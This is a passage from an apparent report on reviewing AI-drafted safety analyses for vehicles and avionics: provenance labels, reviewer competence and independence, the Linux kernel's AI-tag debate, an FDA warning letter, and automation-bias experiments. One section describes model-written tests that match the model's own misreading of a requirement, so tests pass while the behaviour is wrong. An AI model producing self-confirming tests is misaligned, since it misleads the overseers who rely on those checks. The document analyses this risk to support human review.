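DO-178C leaves less room for argument than ISO 26262, the standard for cars. A company can't skip a required review by arguing that its engineers would notice any serious mistake later. An assessor can also confirm fairly easily that the review took place. Under ISO 26262, the decision depends on how likely an error is to be caught, which is a matter of judgement.

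DO-330 includes guidance on when a company may use a lower qualification level than the table gives. One consideration is how likely other activities are to detect the same errors. The company has to coordinate the change closely with the authority and document it in its certification plan. Pothon notes that an earlier version of this allowance was difficult to apply, and he is unsure whether the new one will be easier.

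The weakness of the aviation approach is that section 12.2 doesn't require the company to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If an engineer skims 300 AI-drafted test cases and approves them all, the record might look much the same as if the engineer had checked every one.

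## What a label on AI-drafted material should record

A label on an AI-drafted row may need to record one word or the row's full history, depending on what engineers will use it for. They may want to keep unapproved rows out of the safety case, decide how to review a row, or find every row that a faulty model wrote. These tasks require different things, all of which people often call a "label": a visible mark, a provenance record and a review status.

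### Mark, record and status

The mark is a short notice on the row, such as "AI-drafted, not approved". A colleague who sees it knows not to copy the row into the safety case, and a reviewer knows that perhaps nobody has thought about the empty driver's seat yet. The mark has to stay on the row when someone exports the table or pastes part of it into an email, because a person reading the copy may have no other way to know that the row is an unapproved AI draft.

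The provenance record lists which model wrote what, the inputs it used, and what people then did with the output. It is usually too long to print beside the row. Engineers need it most when a model or source document turns out to be faulty and they have to find everything it affected.

The review status shows whether people may rely on the row now. It might be "draft", "approved", "rejected" or "suspended". A company can set up its software so that the safety case accepts only approved rows, which is safer than relying on people to notice a mark. An approved row can become "suspended" if someone later finds a reason to doubt it.

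A row's origin and its status are separate facts. When an engineer accepts an AI-drafted row, it is no longer a draft, but a model still proposed it. A team that replaces "AI-drafted" with "approved" deletes the only sign of the row's origin.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses STPA to draft hazard analyses. Engineers can always read the draft, but to prevent premature use, the tool won't turn it into a PDF or email it while automatic checks are finding errors. An engineer can override this only by giving a reason, which the tool stores word for word. Under the rule for AI drafts, a company would also block the PDF and email until a person had approved the draft.

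### The record for the parking-brake row

The table shows what a useful record might contain for the parking-brake row, before and after the engineer's correction. The model, the dates and the reviewer are invented.

| Field | When the model drafts the row | After the engineer's correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Model and version** | Drafter 4.2 | Drafter 4.2 |
| **Date** | Drafted 2 March | Approved 9 March |
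| **Prompt and sources** | Prompt 17; brake description, issue C | The same, plus a calculation of how fast the car would roll |
| **Part the model wrote** | Whole row | Hazardous event, S3 and E4 |
| **Human edits** | None | C2 changed to C3, so ASIL C became ASIL D |
| **Reviewer** | None | Jana Weber, brake safety engineer |
| **Decision** | None | S3 and E4 accepted, C2 corrected, row approved |
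| **Reason** | The driver can stop the car with the brake pedal | The driver may have left the car, and people downhill could not get clear |
| **Status** | Draft | Approved |

The company has to keep both columns. If the second overwrote the first, nobody could later see that the model's rating was C2 or that it was based on a driver being in the car. A team could also use these corrections to see which ratings its model tends to get wrong.

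The decision field covers S3 and E4 even though Weber didn't change them. If the record listed only edits, a reader couldn't tell a rating she checked and agreed with from one she never looked at. Storing the time of each decision would also expose approvals made in a rush.

Engineers shouldn't have to fill in most of this by hand. Each time Tetteh and colleagues' tool calls a language model, it logs the time, the step of the analysis, the model and its settings. It also writes a summary of each run, including the version of the tool and the system under analysis. Tetteh and colleagues consider unlogged calls and confusion over which model version produced which part to be hazards in themselves.

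By default, their log stores only a hash of each prompt and answer. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. This keeps confidential designs out of the log, but nobody can turn a hash back into the original prompt. Someone investigating the C2 rating would want to read what the engineer told the model about the brake, so the company would also need to store the full prompt somewhere secure.

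A manufacturer may also receive hazard tables from suppliers whose records look different from its own. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV. It describes history in terms of entities (such as documents), the activities that use or produce them, and the agents (people, organisations or software) responsible for those activities.

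In PROV, the draft row and the corrected row would be two entities, with the second derived from the first. Drafting would be an activity that used the brake description and involved Drafter 4.2. Reviewing would be another activity, involving Weber. PROV doesn't define what "approved" means in a safety project or what counts as a good reason for C3, so the companies would have to agree on both themselves.

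### Tracing a fault in the model

Suppose that in September another team discovers that Drafter 4.2 often assumes there is a driver in the car. By then, four projects have used it for 900 approved rows. With good records, the company can deal with this in steps:

1. **Find the rows.** A search for Drafter 4.2 returns all 900.
2. **Find the ratings that could be wrong.** In 760 rows the model's controllability rating is still in place, and 90 of those concern a parked car. The engineers suspend the 90 and check them first.
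3. **Follow the consequences.** Each suspended row leads to a safety goal, then to requirements and tests. Any claim in the safety case that relies on the row loses that support for now.
4. **Check again and record the result.** An engineer rates each situation afresh and enters a new decision with a new date. The old one stays in the record.

The parking-brake row is among the 900, but Weber gave it the C3 rating and her reason mentions the empty seat, so someone can confirm it in a minute. One of the 90 might concern an electric window that closes by itself in a parked car. The model might have rated that row as though an adult were there to press the switch. If the new rating raises the ASIL, the company may have to redo some of the development work on the window.

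The same search works for a faulty source. If issue C of the brake description gave the wrong clamping force, engineers could look for every row that used that issue, whichever model or person wrote the row.

Omissions are harder to trace, because a row the model never proposed has no record. If Drafter 4.2 does not adequately account for empty cars, it has probably also left out hazards that arise only in them. The company therefore needs a record for each run of the model as well as for each row. The run records would show which hazard tables the model helped to draft, and engineers would have to search those tables for gaps.

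The record also has to include the exact version of the model. The provider of an online model may update it without changing its name. If one version is later found to be faulty, the label "written with an AI assistant" won't distinguish the documents it drafted from those drafted by sound versions. If the provider doesn't disclose the version, the date of drafting at least narrows down which documents might be affected.

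### The Linux kernel's experience

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a large project in which developers submit changes, called patches, and maintainers review them. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, as shipped with kernel 7.0 in 2026, told contributors to label AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" tag giving the name of the AI tool and the model version.

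The developers soon argued about what the tag should contain. In a proposal that Corbet (2026) circulated in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Christian Brauner complained that naming models gave AI companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased models with secret names. Under a later version of the kernel documentation, developers were asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

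A label that omits the model version may be enough for a reviewer deciding how closely to read a patch, but it wouldn't help anyone trace a fault in one version. A safety team needs to record the version, even if it has to use a private code name. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, suggested adding what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests. This would be useful in safety work too, because a controllability rating proposed by a model needs a different check from text whose wording the model only tidied.

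In October 2026, a meeting of about 30 kernel developers agreed to drop the AI-use tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag on only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10 per cent. One maintainer at the meeting guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash.

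The current kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag. It still forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by", the line in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. This is a weaker safeguard than having a qualified checker approve a hazard table, because the person signing may be the one who asked the model for the code. But a maintainer still decides whether to accept the code.

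Maintainers also want to know how a patch was made. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests that contributors list the tools they used, the prompts or a summary of them, the parts affected and how they tested the result. These are close to the fields in the parking-brake record. The rules for AI-assisted bug fixes add a worthwhile requirement that the report make clear if nobody could build or test the fix. A HARA record could likewise note what the reviewer didn't check.

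Participants at the meeting suggested putting such information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, because it didn't need to be in the permanent changelog. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. A cover letter can direct a reviewer's attention, but investigators tracing a fault years later need a record that stays attached to the work.

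### Objections to labelling

A label might seem to add nothing if every row gets the same careful review. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, takes a similar view. When Laurent Pinchart asked to keep some form of disclosure, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers as well. Torvalds cares whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they used to write it.

The comparison with compilers partly supports labelling. Makers of safety-critical software record which compiler version they used so that they can find the affected products if it turns out to have a bug. The comparison is also imperfect, because a compiler translates code that someone has already written, while a drafting model may supply the judgement itself. Two reviews can follow the same procedure but look for different mistakes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, argued in July 2026 for keeping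 the tag because it showed him that he had to evaluate a patch differently from one made only by a person. Even if he was wrong, labels would still be useful for tracing errors, since reviewers will miss some whatever they know about a row's author.

Labels could also make reviews worse. A reviewer might reject sound work because a model wrote it, or check work less carefully because it has no label. Kernel maintainers may reject AI-assisted patches outright or review them at a lower priority, so contributors have some reason to fear the label. If the guess about how many contributors use language models was even roughly right, most AI-assisted patches were untagged, and a maintainer who checked untagged patches less carefully would have done so for most of the AI-assisted ones.

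A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in AI drafts when there are no labels. With labels, they catch 80 per cent in labelled drafts but only 50 per cent in unlabelled ones, because they assume a person wrote those. If engineers label a share x of their AI drafts, and errors are spread evenly, the reviewers catch

0.8x + 0.5(1 − x)

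of the errors. This equals 0.6 when x is one third. If engineers label fewer than a third of their AI drafts, labelling makes the review worse than having no labels at all. At the kernel's 10 per cent, reviewers would catch 53 per cent. Even with complete labelling, they might pay less attention to rows that people really did write.

These percentages are invented, and the kernel's figures can't replace them because LWN counted tags, not the mistakes reviewers found. A company could measure the effect by planting the same errors in two copies of a hazard table and labelling the rows in only one. It would then give each copy to a different group of reviewers and count the errors each group caught and the correct rows each group rejected.

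The best safeguard is to record an origin for every row, such as "engineer", "AI-drafted", "copied from an earlier project" or "unknown", so that a blank never implies that a person wrote it. Every row can also get the same minimum check, so that the label only adds questions to the review. At the kernel meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another developer said he would find it useful.

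After an engineer has rewritten a model's paragraph four times, it may be impossible to say which ideas came from whom. Under the kernel guidelines, which don't use a percentage, a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up still counts as tool-generated, but spelling corrections and automatic reformatting don't. Contributors who are unsure should disclose the tool's use.

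In a HARA row, the origin of each rating can easily be recorded separately. This is harder for a safety argument in ordinary prose, so it is sensible to keep the model's first draft, the final version and a note of which section the draft affected. Even an engineer who deletes the draft and starts again may be influenced by an assumption in it, such as that someone is in the driver's seat. If text rewritten in this way is labelled too, almost everything may eventually be marked "AI-drafted". Reviewers would then learn very little from the mark, though the detailed record would still be useful for tracing.

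The kernel's experience supports the last objection, that people won't disclose their use of AI. One developer argued on the mailing list that nobody can enforce disclosure, because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise definitively. According to Corbet, at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

Software that recognises AI writing isn't yet a good substitute for a label. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, programs distinguished human assurance cases from machine-generated ones with an F1 score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But there were only 46 human cases against 217 from GPT-4o, so a program that classified every case as machine-written would have been right 83 per cent of the time. In addition, 39 of the human cases came from one drone dataset with a different structure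 from the others, and the programs may partly have been recognising that structure. GPT-4o also wrote its cases in full, and it would be much harder to recognise a single AI-drafted controllability rating or a paragraph that an engineer has edited.

Pinchart replies, as reported in *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA* (2026), that a disclosure rule sets expectations even if some people cheat. A safety company can do more than set expectations, because it employs its engineers and chooses their tools. It can provide a drafting assistant that writes the provenance record automatically, so that honest disclosure takes no extra effort. Managers can also help by not treating an AI-drafted row as a sign of laziness. Someone could still paste in text from a private chatbot, which is another reason to give every row the minimum check, whatever its label.

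## Who may approve a draft

In the parking-brake record, Jana Weber, a brake safety engineer, approved the corrected row. Her job title suggests she was suitable to do so, but a title is weak evidence. Her approval is useful only if she could recognise a wrong rating, had the material to check it against and was free to reject it. How involved she was in producing the draft also matters.

### What makes a reviewer qualified

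Safety standards tie competence to the task. Part 2 of ISO 26262 calls for organisations to manage competence so that people's abilities match their responsibilities. IEC 61508 requires companies to judge competence for the particular application, and to demand more of it where a failure would be worse or the design is newer. US drug regulations require everyone who makes drugs to have the education, training and experience for their assigned functions. So nobody is qualified to approve safety documents in general. An engineer with ten years' experience of engine controllers may be qualified to review a fault tree for a fuel pump, but not to judge whether a pedestrian could avoid a rolling car.

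The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the draft. The same drug regulations make a company's quality control unit responsible for "approving or rejecting" procedures and specifications. If Weber could only comment on the row and a project manager could accept it anyway, her name on it would show that she had read it but not that she agreed with it.

Finally, the reviewer needs access to the inputs. For the parking brake, these include the brake description, the driving situations, and the prompt and documents that the model received. With only the finished table, Weber could confirm little more than that S3, E4 and C2 give ASIL C.

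### Five kinds of competence

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions. The last column applies them to the parking-brake row.

| Dimension | What it covers | What it adds to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | How the system works and how failures spread through it | Knowing what could make the motor release the brake |
| Standards expertise | Safety standards and approval procedures | Knowing how ISO 26262 defines controllability |
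| Operational experience | How products have really failed in use | Remembering cars that rolled away after the driver got out |
| Contextual understanding | How the same failure differs between places and users | Seeing that a steep street by a school is not a flat car park |
| Judgment | Estimating risk, learned by comparing predictions with outcomes | Deciding whether people downhill could get clear in six seconds |

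Siddique gives the example of a compliance specialist who has memorised ISO 26262 but doesn't understand a car's control systems well enough to recognise an unfamiliar failure. This person could easily approve the C2 row because its ratings are in the right format and add up to ASIL C. The stated reason also fits the definition of C2, since it says the driver can stop the car with the pedal. A good specialist might ask whose reactions the rating covers, which could expose the mistake, but someone would still have to know that people park on hills and walk away.

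A standards specialist may be an especially poor choice to approve an AI draft. Siddique thinks language models are good at work that depends on standards and documentation, but that their gaps in experience, context and judgment are hard to fill with more information. If so, the specialist and the model are strong in the same areas. A company should instead look for a reviewer whose experience, judgment and knowledge of the context can fill the model's gaps.

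This argument is limited because Siddique's five dimensions describe competence, but nobody has measured reviewers or models against them. The models in SAFARI were also poor at choosing ratings, so a company can't assume a draft applies the standard correctly. Someone who knows ISO 26262 well still has to be involved.

Few people are strong in all five dimensions. Siddique says that such people have often spent years as domain experts before moving into safety, or the reverse, and that a company can't design its processes around finding them. A team can cover the gaps, for example with a brake engineer, a standards specialist and someone from the workshop who has seen brakes fail. But if each approves only the part they understand, nobody may have considered the row as a whole. One person should therefore approve the complete row after hearing from the others, and the record should show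 who checked what.

### What a signature asserts

By signing the row, Weber asserts that she compared it with the design and the driving situations, that she judges the ratings right for this use, and that she was competent and authorised to decide. She doesn't assert that she wrote the row or that it is certainly true. If she never opened the brake description, her assertion is false even if C3 is the correct rating.

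Weber's signature also covers only the version she saw. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) points out that a genuine approval may belong to an earlier version of a document. Koch proposes software that ties each approval to the exact content and checks the match again just before anyone acts on the approval. If a colleague changed E4 to E3 after Weber had signed, the row would automatically lose its approval. Koch presents this as a design and doesn't claim to have shown that it works better in practice.

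Licensed engineers in the United States have an older and stricter duty. State laws generally allow a professional engineer to seal a drawing or report only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work, which usually means direct control and personal supervision. Licensing boards discipline engineers for "plan stamping", or sealing finished work they had no part in directing. Many states exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing, so this duty doesn't apply to most people who write HARAs.

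By that standard, carefully reading a finished AI draft might not be enough. An engineer who uses LASAR directs the work by checking the selection of driving situations before the model rates them, but one who receives the finished table from Nouri and colleagues' chain of six prompts hasn't directed the analysis.

Responsible charge is more relevant to AI drafts, even if it exists to stop engineers from lending their seals to unqualified people and supervising a model is nothing like supervising a junior colleague, who can ask when unsure. An engineer who has directed the work knows which assumptions went into it, while a reviewer who arrives at the end has to reconstruct them and may need to repeat much of the analysis.

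### The FDA's letter to Purolea

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied a similar principle in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a small drug manufacturer in Michigan. The letter followed a three-day inspection in October 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a company for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

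The company told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. These documents have a similar role to hazard analyses, because workers follow them and a mistake can end up in the medicine.

The inspectors also found that the company had sold drugs without first carrying out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

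FDA based its AI finding on two regulations:

- **21 CFR 211.22(c)** makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. FDA treated the company's failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of this rule.
- **21 CFR 211.100** requires written procedures for production and process control. FDA cited it for the missing process validation.

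If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, FDA requires any output or recommendation from an AI agent to be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. This is close to the second and third parts of the rule for AI drafts, but FDA didn't ask the company to label the documents.

FDA separately listed many other problems at the plant. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company released products without testing them for microbes, didn't properly test its ingredients, and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. FDA also classed two of the company's products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs. A company with these problems might well have broken the rules without AI, so the case is poor evidence that AI makes manufacturers less safe.

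FDA's warning letter is evidence of how a regulator treats an unreviewed draft. FDA didn't identify a particular error in the AI-written specifications or procedures, and didn't need to, because failing to review them was already a violation. It also relied on existing regulations that don't mention AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the action didn't mean the agency was against AI, and the letter allows the company to use it again.

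The reply about process validation also shows why a reviewer's competence matters. The AI agent had left something out, and nobody at the company knew enough to notice. Checking the parking-brake row takes a reviewer who knows more than the standard contains, but Purolea seems to have lacked someone who knew the basic regulations. An "authorized human representative" who didn't know them either could have read and signed every document without noticing anything missing. FDA told the company to hire a qualified consultant if it resumed production.

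### Separating drafting from approval

The FDA rule gives the final decision to the quality unit, not to whoever asked the AI for the document. Safety standards often separate drafting from approval too, because an author who wrote the row assuming that a driver was in the car will probably make the same assumption when checking it. Authors may also have a deadline to meet or be reluctant to admit a mistake.

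ISO 26262 has four degrees of independence, which 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a guide to safety work on parking brakes, describes roughly as follows:

- **I0:** The company should carry out the check, and if it does, someone other than the author must do it.
- **I1:** The company must have a different person carry out the check.
- **I2:** The checker must come from a different team and not report to the same direct superior.
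- **I3:** The checker must come from a different department or organisation, with independent management, resources and authority over release.

For most documents, the required degree of independence rises with the ASIL, but the 2018 edition requires I3 for the review of the HARA whatever the ASIL. This is sensible because wrongly rating a hazard ASIL A in the HARA could otherwise lower the degree of independence required for the review meant to catch that error.

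These degrees apply to what ISO 26262 calls confirmation measures, which include reviews of important documents against the standard. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared ISO 26262 with an aviation standard for electronic hardware shortly before the second edition of ISO 26262 appeared. It noted that ISO 26262 required independence only for confirmation measures, so an engineer's everyday check of a colleague's row could be much less formal.

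An independent reviewer from another department is less likely to share the author's assumptions or deadline, but also less likely to know the brake. An I3 reviewer may be the standards specialist who would accept C2. So a project needs both the I3 review and a check by someone like Weber. Weber can correct the rating, and the independent reviewer can then ask how she knows that nobody could stop the car and how she looked for missing situations.

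ISO also requires projects to validate the HARA's assumptions about human behaviour, including controllability, later in development. This validation may still miss the C2 error. If the team believes that the driver can stop the car with the pedal, it will probably test this by putting drivers in cars and releasing the parking brake. The drivers will stop the car, and the test will appear to confirm the rating.

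DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, this means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. For quality assurance, it also includes the authority to make sure that problems get corrected. The number of objectives that need independence depends on the software level:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
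|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

At levels C and D, only quality assurance objectives need independence, so the engineer who wrote a requirement may also verify it. Level B requires independence for 13 more objectives, which Holloway and Graydon list. Ten concern whether requirements, algorithms, code and data are correct, and three concern how thoroughly the tests cover the software. DO-178C allows a colleague from the same team to do the independent verification.

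The definition also allows a company to use a tool to achieve "equivalence to the human verification activity". But the company can't use this allowance to replace the independent human verifier with an unqualified language model, because section 12.2 requires it to qualify the model unless someone verifies the model's findings.

### Is the person who wrote the prompt the author?

Suppose Weber's colleague Roth wrote the prompt for the parking-brake HARA and wants to approve the result himself. Where independence applies, both standards require a reviewer other than the author or developer, but neither was written for documents worded by a model. Roth can't be the independent reviewer if he counts as the author, though perhaps he can if the model does.

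There are good reasons to call the engineer who prompted the model the author. He decided what information about the brake to give the model, and if he forgot to mention that drivers leave their cars, he may not think of it when he reads the answer either. He probably also wants the table finished. Engineers don't normally treat a tool as an author, and a programmer who uses a compiler is still the developer of the program. It would also be absurd to treat the model as the author, because any engineer could then become independent of their own work by having a model write it down.

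The case against is that Roth never decided on C2. He may have typed two sentences and received 300 rows, most of which he has never thought about. Because he has no pride invested in them, he may find it easier to reject one than if he had argued for it in a workshop. Calling him the author could also mislead a reviewer, much as a missing label would. In an automated process, there might be no obvious prompter, because one engineer wrote the prompt months before another ran it.

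The second answer describes what happened more accurately, but it doesn't make Roth an independent reviewer. If nobody has thought about the row before he checks it, he is doing work that an author would normally have done before the review, and the row still needs a second person wherever the standard requires one. So under either answer, Roth may check and correct the draft, but his check shouldn't count as the independent one.

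Where no independence is required, such as when verifying a requirement for level C software, Roth can approve the draft himself if he is qualified. He should compare the draft with the system requirements and the design, not with his prompt, because comparing it with the prompt would only show whether the model did what he asked.

The parking-brake record lists "Prompt 17" but not the person who wrote it. Adding that name would let an assessor see whether the same person wrote the prompt and approved the draft.

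A HARA written by hand already needs an independent review, so using AI doesn't add the second person. A company could still object that requiring two people for every important draft wastes the time AI saved, and a small firm may have only two people who understand the brake. AI does save drafting time, but the overall saving depends on how long Roth needs to do the thinking that the model didn't do.

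### A second engineer using the same model

Suppose Roth checks the draft and sends it to Weber, who works in a different department. Weber pastes the row into the same model and asks whether C2 is right. The reply is that it is, because the driver can use the brake pedal, and Weber approves the row.

This might satisfy I3 on paper, since the reviewer has a different manager and budget. But if Weber simply accepted the model's answer, the draft and the review both depend on the same assumption by the same model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses a software verification standard's distinction between managerial independence, which concerns who controls the verifier, and technical independence, which concerns whether the verifier works from separate material and reasoning. Weber has managerial independence but lacks technical independence.

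The company loses some protection against errors if Weber relies on the model. As a rough calculation with invented figures, suppose Roth and Weber would each miss one wrong row in five. If their misses are unrelated, one wrong row in 25 gets past both. If Weber relies on the model and so misses four out of five of the rows Roth missed, four in 25 get past both. The record would show two approvals in either case.

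Opening a new chat or rewording the question doesn't solve this. Koch accepts that a fresh start can reduce confirmation bias, but argues that a language model's review can't establish organisational independence. Weber could have used the model more safely by rating the situation herself first and then asking it for objections. The record should therefore name any AI tool used for the review, as well as the one used for the draft. Siddique similarly wants assessors to ask how people and AI worked together on each analysis.

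### Code and tests from one misread requirement

The same dependence can arise when one model writes both the software and its tests. Take this requirement for the parking brake: "Apply the brake when the driver's seat is empty or the ignition is off and the car is stationary." The engineers meant that the car must be stationary in either case, but a model could take "stationary" to apply only to the ignition condition, so that an empty seat would trigger the brake at any speed.

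| Situation | What the engineers meant | What the code does | What the test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition off, driver in seat, car stationary | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Ignition on, seat empty, car stationary | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Ignition on, driver in seat, 100 km/h | Don't apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| Ignition on, faulty sensor reports an empty seat, 100 km/h | Don't apply | **Apply** | **Apply** |

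All four tests pass, but in the last one the expected result is that the car applies its parking brake on the motorway because of a faulty seat sensor. More tests wouldn't help if the model based their expected results on the same reading of the sentence.

Sion and April describe a failure in which code and tests match each other but not the specification. They argue that this can happen even when the model isn't trying to cheat, but they didn't observe it in their experiment, where the AI-written programs were correct. However, when they planted 46 faults in three services, the tests written by the model that built the software missed some that a separate run, without access to that model's work, detected. A correct program with incomplete tests is safe at first, but a later change could break something that no test covers.

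DO-178C has a rule intended to prevent this kind of shared mistake. Where the tests of code against its detailed requirements need independence, the person who creates the test cases must not be the one who wrote the code. Roth and Weber could comply by prompting the same model, Roth for the code and Weber for the tests. But if neither of them worked out what "stationary" means, the model's interpretation would still determine both the code and the tests. The rule relies on different people bringing different interpretations, so Weber has to write down the expected results herself, or at least derive them from the requirement before looking at the model's.

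Even then, Weber might misread the sentence in the same way as the model. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently by different people tended to fail in related ways. An ambiguous requirement can mislead anyone, so it is best to fix it before the model writes any code. Sion and April propose that a person approve in advance what the tests must demonstrate, with any ambiguity listed as an open question. Here, the question would be whether an empty seat should ever trigger the brake while the car is moving. The engineer who wrote the requirement could answer it immediately, and a reviewer could find the danger in the hazard table.

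## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

The rule for AI drafts only works if the person checking a draft is likely to notice an error. In the parking-brake example, Weber notices that the model wrote the row as if a driver were in the car. Experiments on people who receive automated advice suggest that another competent engineer could easily have accepted it.

### Automation bias and anchoring

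Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of judging for oneself. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong suggestion, for example by approving the C2 rating. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine didn't point it out, such as a hazard the model never listed.

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a computer aid that was usually right did worse than those without one. The aided volunteers missed events when the aid gave no alert, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always correct. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes the researchers' explanation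 that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. People had no reason to trust the wheel, so a reviewer who distrusts language models may still be influenced by seeing C2 first.

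Experience seems to help people catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

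| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, so an engineer's years of experience are weak evidence that they would reject a bad rating from a model.

People reject a lot of bad advice in ordinary work. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of heart traces that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the machine's reading in a quarter of the cases, so they must have caught most of the errors, but about 10 per cent of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

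### Trials with language models

The closest evidence on language models also comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

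Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given faulty ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with faulty ones.

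The effect on the faulty cases was probably larger than these averages show. If the errors didn't affect the three sound cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each faulty one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

However, the trial had no group working without AI, so its result combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Some doctors given faulty advice may have reached the wrong diagnosis on their own, when good advice would have corrected them.

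*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, published in 2024, that did include doctors without AI. Fifty doctors worked on up to six cases each, and half of the doctors had access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. So the doctors with access to the model didn't gain much from it, although its answers were better than theirs. People who misjudge when to trust a machine can also ignore it when it is right.

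*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. It also reports that an explanation from the AI doesn't reliably help and can even increase trust in a wrong answer. Both findings matter for hazard tables, because an engineer can't look up the controllability of a rolling car in a specification, and drafting assistants such as LASAR give reasons with their ratings. Those reasons make a rating easier to challenge, but they could also make a wrong one more convincing.

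Some evidence suggests that AI output doesn't strongly influence specialists in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who didn't. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, so the specialists don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers planted no errors, so the result doesn't show how many the specialists would have caught.

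None of these experiments used safety engineers. An engineer reviewing a hazard table may have days instead of minutes and can ask a colleague about the design. But competent engineers can disagree about a controllability rating, whereas a doctor's case has an established diagnosis, so reviewers can more easily persuade themselves to accept a C2 rating. The table may also have 300 similar rows. Graydon and Lehman say that nobody knows how well people supervise a model's safety arguments, and call for experiments to find out.

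### Siddique's model of people working with AI

Without such experiments, Siddique has tried to work out mathematically what happens when engineers start from an AI draft. He uses the term "competence shadow" for the hazards that engineers fail to consider because a draft has narrowed their thinking.

Suppose AI finds a share A of all the hazards in a product, and a person working alone would find a share H. If AI drafts the analysis and one person reviews it, the share they find together is

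A + (1 − A) × f × e × r × t × H

The first term is what AI found. The second is what the reviewer adds from the hazards that AI missed. Four factors between 0 and 1 reduce the reviewer's contribution:

| Factor | What it represents | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| f (framing) | How much of the range of possible hazards the reviewer still considers after reading the draft | 0.8 |
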